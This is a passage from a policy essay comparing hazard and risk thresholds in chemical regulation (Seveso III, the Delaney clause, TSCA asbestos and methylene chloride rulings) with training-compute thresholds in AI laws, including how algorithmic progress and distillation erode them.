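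A company can't escape by storing several substances in amounts just below their individual thresholds, either. For each substance, the operator divides the quantity on the site by the threshold, then adds up the results separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. If any total reaches 1, the directive applies. For example, a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 2.5 tonnes of hydrogen sulphide, whose lower threshold is 5 tonnes, has a total for health hazards of:

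6 ÷ 10 + 2.5 ÷ 5 = 1.1

The site is therefore in the lower tier, even though neither substance alone would put it there. These rules do not stop a company from moving half its stock to a separate location. That may be acceptable if a single accident could no longer release the whole stock, but not if the two places are close enough for a fire to spread between them.

Having two tiers also reduces the incentive to stay just below a threshold, because each one adds only some of the duties. If all the duties started at 10 tonnes, an operator would save more by stopping at 9.9 tonnes.

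### When the line stops matching the danger

The weight of chlorine on a site is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the harm an accident could do. Proxies can become less accurate as technology changes. If a new process allowed 5 tonnes of a substance to do as much damage as 10 tonnes used to, a 10-tonne threshold would miss sites that legislators had meant to include. If safer storage became common, the threshold would flag more and more harmless sites.

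Avoidance also weakens a proxy. Quantity may predict danger well until companies start keeping their quantities below the threshold to avoid regulation. The sites below the threshold are then no longer the naturally safe ones. Economists call this kind of effect Goodhart's law. AI laws that use training compute as a trigger face the same two problems.

In the invented example, if the trigger for scrutiny made seven catches instead of nine, it would cost 3,097 units, still slightly less than the 3,227 for estimation. With six catches, it would cost 4,096 units, more than estimation. If changing technology reduced the trigger's catches by 10 percent a year, estimation would be cheaper by the third year, provided that the assessors kept up with the technology.

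Regulators may not notice the decline. Seveso III defines a major accident as one at a site the directive covers, so statistics based on that definition leave out accidents at sites below the thresholds. Those accidents are the false negatives that would show whether the thresholds are too high. To find them, a regulator would have to collect accident reports from smaller sites too, or inspect a random sample of those sites.

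The categories can also miss new dangers. The Commission calls hydrogen and battery safety critical concerns, especially in storage such as warehouses. The directive sets thresholds of 5 and 50 tonnes for hydrogen but has no entry for batteries, so it covers a battery warehouse only if the contents fall under another entry.

### Keeping a trigger up to date

Review dates are the simplest remedy. Under Seveso III, the Commission must report on the directive every four years, and in the first report it had to assess whether the directive's scope needed to change. The first two reports were due by the end of September 2020 and September 2024, but each came out about a year late. The 2025 report covers the period up to 2022, so its newest accident figures were almost three years old when it came out. A delay that long is tolerable for chlorine, whose toxicity does not change, but would be too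 long for a trigger that caught a tenth fewer cases each year.

A review also changes nothing by itself. Legislators could force a decision by making the trigger expire unless they renewed it, but a deadlock would then leave the danger unregulated. If a missed danger could be catastrophic, it would be safer to keep the old trigger in force until a replacement was ready.

Legislators can instead delegate updates to an agency. Seveso III lets the Commission revise most of its technical annexes, including those on the contents of safety reports and emergency plans, unless the Parliament or the member states object within two months. The Commission cannot revise the annex that contains the quantities, so changing who has to write a safety report requires new legislation.

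Letting only legislators change the quantities makes it harder for industry to get them raised quietly, but also harder to lower them when a danger grows. A legislature worried mainly about false negatives could let the agency lower a threshold on its own and require a vote to raise one, though an agency with that power might keep adding harmless sites.

The directive does update automatically in one way. Besides naming particular substances, it sets thresholds for whole hazard classes defined in CLP, the EU's classification law. When regulators put a substance in the most acutely toxic category, for example, it normally becomes subject to thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes without any change to the directive. The range of substances covered can therefore grow as toxicologists learn more, while the quantities for each class stay fixed.

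Rebuttal deals with false positives. In the invented example, suppose that a flag means a ban, but that all 99 flagged activities can apply for an exemption at a cost of 2 units each. The regulator correctly exempts 80 of the 90 safe activities and mistakenly exempts one of the nine dangerous ones. The total is:

198 for applications + 500 for banned safe activities + 2,000 for missed dangers = 2,698

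That is about half the loss under the ban without exemptions, and well below the 4,200 under case-by-case estimation. The single mistaken exemption adds more to the loss as H grows, and if H exceeds about 3,800, the ban without exemptions results in a smaller loss. Rebuttal is therefore most useful when the possible harm is limited or when regulators can check the evidence reliably.

Exempting a substance from Seveso III is slow. The Commission first has to assess whether the substance could, in practice, cause a major accident under foreseeable conditions. If it could not, the Commission may propose an exemption, which the Parliament and the Council must then approve. This guards against hasty mistakes but does little to help a company with a good case. Australia's gene technology regulator was also worried about delay when it refused to write exemptions for safer gene drives into its regulations.

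Rebuttal doesn't correct false negatives, because a company below the threshold has no reason to volunteer evidence that its activity is dangerous. To catch these cases, regulators need the power to apply the rules to an activity that has not met the usual trigger. Seveso III does this for some substances outside the EU's classification law, including waste. It provisionally assigns them to the closest existing category if they could cause a similar accident under the conditions on the site.

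## What happened under each kind of rule: food additives, asbestos and false alarms

Two American laws treat dangerous substances in nearly opposite ways. The Delaney clause bans food additives that cause cancer in animals, however small the risk to people. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) lets the Environmental Protection Agency restrict an industrial chemical only if it finds an unreasonable risk, and until 2016 the agency also had to weigh that risk against the cost of a rule. Both laws are decades old, so their results can be compared with the predictions of supporters of hazard rules and risk assessment.

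### The Delaney clause

The clause is named after James Delaney, a congressman from New York, and is part of a 1958 law that required companies to show that food additives were safe before selling them. The clause bars the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress extended it to colourings in 1960. Unlike most of the EU's pesticide cut-offs, it has no exception for negligible exposure.

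In the 1950s scientists could show that a chemical gave rats tumours, but they had no accepted way to estimate what a far smaller dose would do to people. Officials defended the clause by arguing that nobody knew how little of a carcinogen was enough to cause cancer. Many additives also offered only small benefits, such as a brighter colour, so a mistaken ban would do little harm. These reasons were good at the time, but they became weaker as toxicologists developed ways to estimate risk at low doses and chemists learned to detect traces that nobody could have found in food in 1958.

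Saccharin was the clause's hardest test. In March 1977 FDA announced that it would ban the sweetener, because a Canadian study had found bladder tumours in rats fed a diet of 5 percent saccharin. A person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to get a comparable dose. FDA had removed the main alternative, cyclamate, in 1969, so a ban would have left Americans without a low-calorie sweetener. Congress suspended the ban that November, required a warning label instead, and kept renewing the suspension. Researchers later found that large doses of saccharin form crystals in rats' urine that irritate the bladder, which does not happen in people. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the label requirement.

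The clause led to the wrong decision on saccharin, and Congress had to pass a law to correct it. Saccharin had millions of users who wrote to their representatives. A little-known additive with equally weak evidence against it would probably have disappeared from the market. Löfstedt makes a similar complaint, that governments find exceptions for the chemicals they care about.

### No exception for negligible risks

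The FDA tried to create a more general exception for colourings whose risk was too small to matter. It estimated that the lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. If all 240 million Americans of the time had faced those risks, the orange dye would have caused at most about 0.01 cases of cancer over their lifetimes, and the red dye at most about 27. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the Delaney Clause allowed no exception for either dye.

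In 1988 EPA found that the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin caused cancer, but it kept allowing their residues in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. A federal appeals court held that this broke the law, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

The clause produced odd results for pesticides because it covered residues that became concentrated in processed food, while EPA weighed risks against benefits for fresh food. EPA could therefore have to forbid a residue in ketchup that it allowed on fresh tomatoes. A 1987 National Research Council report, *Regulating Pesticides in Food*, called this the Delaney paradox. It warned that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use.

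In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and set a new standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both fresh and processed food. EPA had to add up exposure from food, drinking water and household use, and normally allow an extra tenfold safety margin for children. This risk-based standard was looser than the hazard-based clause for trace carcinogens, but it was stricter in other ways and gave wider protection, since the clause had never applied to pesticides that harmed the nervous system.

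### Red No. 3

The clause still applies to colourings. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow, and described the decision as "a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). Campaign groups had petitioned for this in 2022, citing two studies in which the dye gave male rats cancer. The FDA thought the tumours came from a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in people, and that people consume far less of the dye than the rats did, but neither point made any legal difference. Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025) notes that other countries still allow some uses. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers have another year.

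The revocation is probably a false positive, though it costs companies little because they can colour sweets with something else. It also weakens the claim that hazard rules are quick. FDA banned Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same rat tumours, but left it in food for another 35 years. The clause required no risk assessment, but FDA still had to apply it. Once it did, its legal case was simple, because it had to show only that the dye caused cancer in an animal.

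### The asbestos ban of 1989

EPA had to prove much more to ban asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. It announced in 1979 that it was considering action. After a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, EPA concluded that no level of exposure was free of risk. In July 1989 it issued a ban on nearly all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

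A federal appeals court in New Orleans, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the ban two years later in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that EPA could use TSCA against it. But the law obliged EPA to choose the "least burdensome" requirements that gave adequate protection, and EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing more. All five options it considered were bans, with different dates. It had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. The court held that EPA had to start with the mildest option and work upwards, and could impose a ban only if nothing milder gave adequate protection.

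The court also objected to the price of saving lives in some product categories. These are EPA's estimates for a period of 13 years:

| Product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

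Dividing the cost of the whole ban by the 148 discounted lives gives $3.0 million to $5.4 million per life. US agencies have in recent years valued a life at $13 million, which is roughly $5 million in 1989 prices. By that measure, the benefits of the whole ban roughly equaled its cost, but the cost exceeded the benefits in each of the four categories in the table. Most of the benefit came from brakes and similar products, which accounted for 102 of the 148 lives. An assessment of the ban only as a whole would not have shown that banning asbestos pipe was a very expensive way to save three people.

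The true cost per life saved was unknown, because EPA had counted lives saved only up to 2000 and treated any later ones as an unquantified bonus. The court pointed out that a worker aged 20 would still be at risk more than 30 years after the period ended. The court was right that EPA could not use deaths it had chosen not to count to justify any price it liked, but a longer period might have made the ban look better. The court also wanted EPA to discount each death from the date of the illness instead of the date of exposure, which would have made the ban look worse.

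### A death is a death

The ruling was most convincing on substitutes. EPA had refused to assess them, even those it knew caused cancer, because it did not want to delay action on a well-known danger. The court replied that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it.

The court said it would have been tempted to uphold the ban on asbestos brakes if the only dispute had been over EPA's figures. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes. But many older vehicles had brake systems designed for asbestos, and a study EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that asbestos-free brakes might not be safe in them. A small rise in road deaths could have cancelled out the lives saved from cancer, and EPA had not tried to estimate that rise.

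The likely substitutes for asbestos pipe were ductile iron and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might be as risky as making asbestos pipe. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives in 13 years, so one extra death from substitutes every four years or so would have cancelled the benefit. The court also cited an estimate of up to 20 deaths a year from PVC plants. That comparison was unfair to EPA, because most of those deaths would have happened with or without the ban. The court needed an estimate of deaths from the extra PVC pipe alone, and nobody had made one.

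The court required EPA to consider the dangers of a replacement only if somebody produced credible evidence of them, so EPA did not have to test every possible replacement. This is a reasonable division of labour, since the makers of asbestos pipe had a strong incentive to look for such evidence.

EPA had also argued that waivers solved the problem of products without substitutes, because a company that found no replacement could apply for more time. The court objected that waivers would be available only in very limited circumstances and shifted the burden of proof to the company. TSCA put that burden on EPA, so the agency could not ban a product first and leave companies to rebut the ban.

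### Thirty-five years to a second ban

Only small parts of the 1989 rule survived. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, they covered flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper, and new uses of asbestos. Companies had already stopped making the listed products. Rothschild (2024) writes that TSCA was long considered a dead letter and that EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the original act.

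The ruling is good evidence that a demanding risk-based law can stop an agency from acting, but much weaker evidence about how many people died as a result. It would be wrong to conclude that it caused 148 deaths, because other pressures also reduced asbestos use. American companies used about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and only a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Workplace limits contributed to the fall, and so did lawsuits, which made asbestos ruinously expensive for companies that had never faced a ban.

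Congress amended TSCA in 2016. The D.C. Circuit (2024) attributes the change to EPA's slow pace, weaknesses in the statute, court decisions, and EPA's interpretation of those decisions. The amended law requires EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors" (as quoted by the Second Circuit). If it is, EPA must restrict the chemical enough that it no longer presents that risk. EPA still considers costs when it chooses between restrictions, but it no longer has to show that its choice is the least burdensome. The law remains risk-based, because EPA must examine how people use a chemical and are exposed to it.

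In March 2024, EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The rule covers brake blocks, gaskets, replacement brakes and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine, with deadlines ranging from months to years. EPA considered rewriting the rule in 2025 but later told the court that it did not intend to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*.

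Chemical companies challenged the rule as too strict, while a union and health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had struck down the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). It held that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members, and it did not consider whether EPA's evidence was good enough. The industry associations, for example, had not shown which companies belonged to them. The lawyer Jon Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive a challenge on appeal. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

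### Fifty-three uses of a solvent

A ruling from the same court two months earlier suggests that the judges might have ruled against the asbestos rule if they had examined the evidence. The earlier case concerned methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed dozens of people, many of them while stripping paint. EPA found in 2020 that 47 of the 53 uses it identified presented an unreasonable risk to health (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). It later replaced those findings with a single finding for the chemical as a whole. In 2024 it banned 40 of the uses and set strict limits for the other 13.

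The court threw out the rule and the risk finding on 15 September 2026. According to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, two of the main reasons were that EPA should have judged each use separately and that it had no adequate evidence for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment. EPA's limit for an eight-hour day was 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing workplace rules, and the court doubted that EPA had justified the difference.

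The assumption about protective equipment was a weak point in EPA's case. If a respirator removes 90 percent of the vapour and half the workers wear one, average exposure is 55 percent of what EPA assumed. But the half without respirators get the full dose, so a rule meant to protect them cannot rely on the average. Under the Delaney clause, an agency would not have needed to know how many workers wore respirators.

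The 2016 amendments therefore removed the cost test but not the burden of proof. EPA was already moving towards narrower assessments before the ruling. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (April 2026) reported a proposal that would let EPA leave out some uses and exposures when evaluating a chemical. That would make each evaluation easier to finish, but EPA could overlook people exposed to several small doses of the same solvent.

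### Regrettable substitution

Chemists call it regrettable substitution when companies replace a harmful substance with one that turns out to be about as bad. The standard example is bisphenol A (BPA), which was common in baby bottles, food cans and till receipts. As regulators and customers turned against it, manufacturers switched to close chemical relatives such as bisphenol S and bisphenol F, often in products labelled "BPA-free".

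In *Bisphenol S and F* (2015), Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies, most of them on cells in the laboratory, and found that the two substitutes had hormonal effects of the same order of magnitude as bisphenol A. Such laboratory studies show that a hazard is likely, but not how many people have been harmed by the switch to these substitutes. The EU restricted bisphenol A in till receipts from January 2020, and many paper makers turned to bisphenol S. Three years later the EU added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because it is toxic to reproduction and disrupts hormones.

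A rule that covers a single molecule encourages companies to switch to an untested substitute, whether the rule is based on hazard or on risk. A rule that covers a whole hazard class works better, but only after somebody has tested and classified the substitute. Until then, a chemical that nobody has studied looks safer than one with a long record of bad results. The EU's 2024 ban on bisphenol A in food packaging also covers other bisphenols once regulators have put them in the most serious hazard classes. Regulators could go further and presume that closely related chemicals share a hazard until manufacturers show otherwise, which would give companies a reason to test substitutes before switching.

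A ban can be worthwhile even if the substitute might be harmful. If a ban's benefits are three times its costs when the replacement is harmless, and zero when the replacement is as harmful as the original, the ban is worth having unless the chance of an equally harmful replacement exceeds two thirds. For many products that chance is much lower, and companies can sometimes avoid needing a replacement, for example by emailing receipts instead of printing them.

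### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Saccharin, asbestos and bisphenol A are famous partly because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of mistake happens. Most of the case studies in the European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* collections were false negatives, in which officials ignored early evidence of harm. The *Introduction* to the second collection, published in 2013, acknowledges that the first left out false positives.

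Hansen and Tickner tried to fill that gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) by looking for precautionary measures that had proved unnecessary. They built on their 2007 review with Martin Krayer von Krauss, for which they searched the scientific and policy literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, then checked each against later evidence.

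Only four of the 88 proved to be false alarms. They were saccharin, the restriction of irradiated food to protect consumers' health, the American response to a feared return of corn blight in the early 1970s, and the 1976 campaign to vaccinate the United States against swine flu. In most of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. Some alarms had never led to regulation. Others involved a trade-off between two risks, and in some cases critics had called something harmless after considering only one kind of harm.

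The review is a useful check on the critics, who were evidently careless with their examples. But four in 88, or about 5 percent, is the share of accusations that proved correct, not the share of precautionary rules that were mistaken. Suppose governments adopted 1,000 such rules and 300 were needless, but critics mostly complained about the other 700. A review of the complaints would find few false alarms even though 30 percent of the rules were mistakes. Including unresolved cases in the total also lowers the percentage. If half of the 88 were unresolved, four out of the remaining 44 would be 9 percent.

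The definition of a false alarm also matters. The ban on asbestos pipe would not have counted as one, because asbestos does cause cancer. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis object mainly to rules like that ban, which require heavy spending to reduce a real but small danger, so counting false alarms does not address their main objection.

Swine flu raises a different problem, because a decision can be right even if the danger never arrives. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine in 1976, no epidemic came, and a few dozen people died of a rare nerve disorder that the vaccine may have triggered. But if officials had faced a 1 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, and vaccination would have prevented half the deaths, the campaign would have saved 2,500 lives on average, far more than the few dozen who died. Judging decisions by what happened would treat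 a reasonable precaution as an error and a lucky gamble as good judgement.

### Europe and the United States

In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener, Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand, researchers tested the common belief that Europe had become more cautious than the United States. To avoid relying on famous cases, some of them had compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment and drawn 100 at random. They then scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each of the 100 more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

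They found no significant difference between Europe and the United States when averaging over all the risks and years. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the most common pattern was no change in which side was stricter. The book's case studies were also mixed, and neither side had a consistent policy of precaution. Europe was more cautious about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about fine particles in the air and mad cow disease in donated blood.

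This is better evidence about general patterns than anecdotes are, but it measures how strict the rules were, not whether they worked. A strict limit based on a risk assessment counts as more cautious than a weak ban based on hazard, so the scores don't distinguish the two approaches. The data also end before the EU adopted REACH in 2006 and its pesticide cut-offs in 2009. And a sample of 100 is too small to show much about rare kinds of risk. If one in a hundred of the listed risks could cause a global catastrophe, there would be a 37 percent chance that the sample contained none of them.

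### Harms that have not happened

All of this evidence comes from bounded harms. Asbestos, the worst of these, has killed very large numbers of people, but over decades, leaving hospital and court records to study. The American cases are therefore fairly good evidence about how each kind of law works in practice. Delaney decisions were easier to defend in court than decisions under TSCA, but the clause handled negligible risks badly. Both laws could leave a known carcinogen in use for 35 years after regulators first acted against it. The cases don't show which kind of law would be better at preventing a catastrophe that has never occurred.

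A few decades without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, so waiting would not soon reveal whether stricter rules reduce the risk. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were 0.1 percent in one country and stricter rules halved it in another, their chances of going 50 years without one would be about 95 and 97.5 percent.

Better data could settle several disputes about ordinary harms. Agencies could keep a public register of every substance they considered, including those they decided not to restrict, with the trigger, the date, the predicted costs and the expected number of deaths. Independent scientists could then re-examine a random sample 10 and 20 years later to estimate error rates for both kinds of rule, which neither Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms nor the transatlantic scores can provide. Researchers could also use differences between countries. Cyclamate has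 been a legal sweetener in much of Europe for decades while the United States has kept it out of food, so they could compare cancer rates among heavy users with those among similar people who avoided it. The register should also track what replaces each restricted substance, because a ban on bisphenol A can look successful if nobody measures its replacement, bisphenol S.

For catastrophes, the most useful records would cover smaller failures that could lead to one, such as laboratory escapes or safety systems that did not work when needed, because these happen often enough to count. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in a hundred tests. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. Inspectors can measure each failure rate within a few years. Independence is much harder to check, because a single problem,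 such as a fault in a shared power supply or a badly trained team, can disable all three safeguards at once.

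## Compute thresholds in AI law

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so legislators who want to prevent one have no accident record to guide them. Most legislators who have written laws for the most capable models have set thresholds based on training compute, which engineers can count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and California set one of 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

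### Counting the operations

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text that developers have divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

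training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

An outsider can reach a similar figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 A100s would take about three months to reach 10^25. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's newer H100s for Llama 3.1. At 40 percent of top speed, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25, about 16 percent more than the formula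 gives. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests comparing the results of the two methods to check what a company declares.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all its parameters would overstate the compute as 6 × 10^25.

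### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale. The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that figure as still in force in September 2026.

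A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties forbids training a larger model.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. American pesticide makers could rebut a presumption by showing that a product's benefits exceeded its risks, but an AI provider can't avoid the duties by showing that its model is useful.

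The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers benchmark results, the number of users and other criteria. This lets it correct false negatives if someone notices them.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary, for instance because training has become more efficient. An amendment takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission has no such power over the quantities of chlorine and other substances in the Seveso directive.

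### America's gates

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Developers training models above it had to tell the government about planned training, report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Critics argued that a fixed threshold could catch routine development while missing smaller, efficiently trained models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

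Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but imposes lighter duties. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law does not prescribe any particular safety standard.

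New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has much the same scope as California's law after amendments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states use revenue only to decide who counts as a "large" developer. One difference is that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how severe the incident is, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

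In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals under consideration, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials could prevent a release by withholding approval. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July 2026 version applied basic duties to anyone who trained a model past a compute threshold and added further duties for companies with more money.

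The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that could limit training. CAISI, a federal office, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop the most advanced ones. Compute is an obvious input, so CAISI could impose a compute cap without Congress writing a number into the law. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

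| Law or bill | Trigger | Main consequence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Rebuttable presumption |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10^26 | Notification and test results | Gate |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26, plus revenue for the fuller duties | Published reports and frameworks | Gate |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26, plus revenue for the fuller duties | Published frameworks, incident reports | Gate |
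| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Set by the regulator | Possible bounds on inputs | Limit |

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend using compute to choose which models regulators should examine more closely. They start from scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute predict text better. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks, including dangerous ones such as hacking. More capable models also attract more users who depend on them, so a failure does more damage.

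Other measures track danger more closely, but regulators can't use them early enough. A developer can estimate compute from its plans before training starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Compute is also easy to calculate, and cloud companies that rent out chips can confirm how much a customer used without learning how its model works.

Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model. Similarly, a factory that cuts its stock of chlorine to escape regulation also reduces the largest possible leak. The argument assumes that the training method stays the same. If the method improves, a developer can stay below the threshold without ending up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler describe such improvements as gradual, but in this field they add up within a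 couple of years.

Training costs also rise with compute, so compute thresholds leave small developers outside the rules. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. Few universities or start-ups would cross either threshold by accident.

Heim and Koessler think compute should trigger notification and further tests, and that the test results, not compute alone, should determine what safety measures a company must take. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute if regulators could lift them once they proved unnecessary. The case for using compute this way is strong, for the same reason as with gene drives in Australian laboratories. A needless notification costs a company with a $14 million training budget very little, while a dangerous model that goes unnoticed could do great harm.

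### A threshold that drifts

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year, a capability that first took 10^25 operations would need only 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, far below the EU threshold. Meanwhile, the largest developers have kept using more compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year.

| Years passed | Compute needed for the original capability | Compute of a leading model that started at 10^25 |
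|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

A regulator would have to lower the threshold over time to keep covering models with the original capability, or raise it to cover only leading models. After two years, these two thresholds would differ by a factor of 144. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss newer models as capable as those it once covered, while covering a growing number that were no longer near the frontier.

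The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. After two years, the original capability would need 3.6 × 10^23 operations at the fastest rate in that range and 3 × 10^24 at the slowest, so the direction of the drift is more certain than its size.

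Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU threshold, and some techniques help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. The compute needed for a given level of performance could therefore be falling faster near the legal thresholds than small experiments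 suggest.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and usually largest stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

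Larger training runs also reduce loss, so efficiency isn't necessarily improving seven times faster now. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power all at once, which would make part of the jump a backlog. If it isn't, and efficiency improves tenfold a year, the original capability would need just 10^23 operations after two years, and a review every four years would be useless.

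### Operations that nobody counts

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a large model uses 200 billion parameters per token and generates a trillion tokens of training text. Generating each token takes only two operations per parameter, so this step requires 4 × 10^23 operations. A small model with 30 billion parameters then trains on five trillion tokens, including the new ones, which uses another 9 × 10^23 operations. The total is 1.3 × 10^24, about an eighth of the EU threshold, although the small model may have gained much of the large one's ability.

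The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also count the compute used to generate synthetic data. This helps little in the example, because most of the relevant compute went into training the large model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, addressed the problem more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used compute costing more than $5 million.

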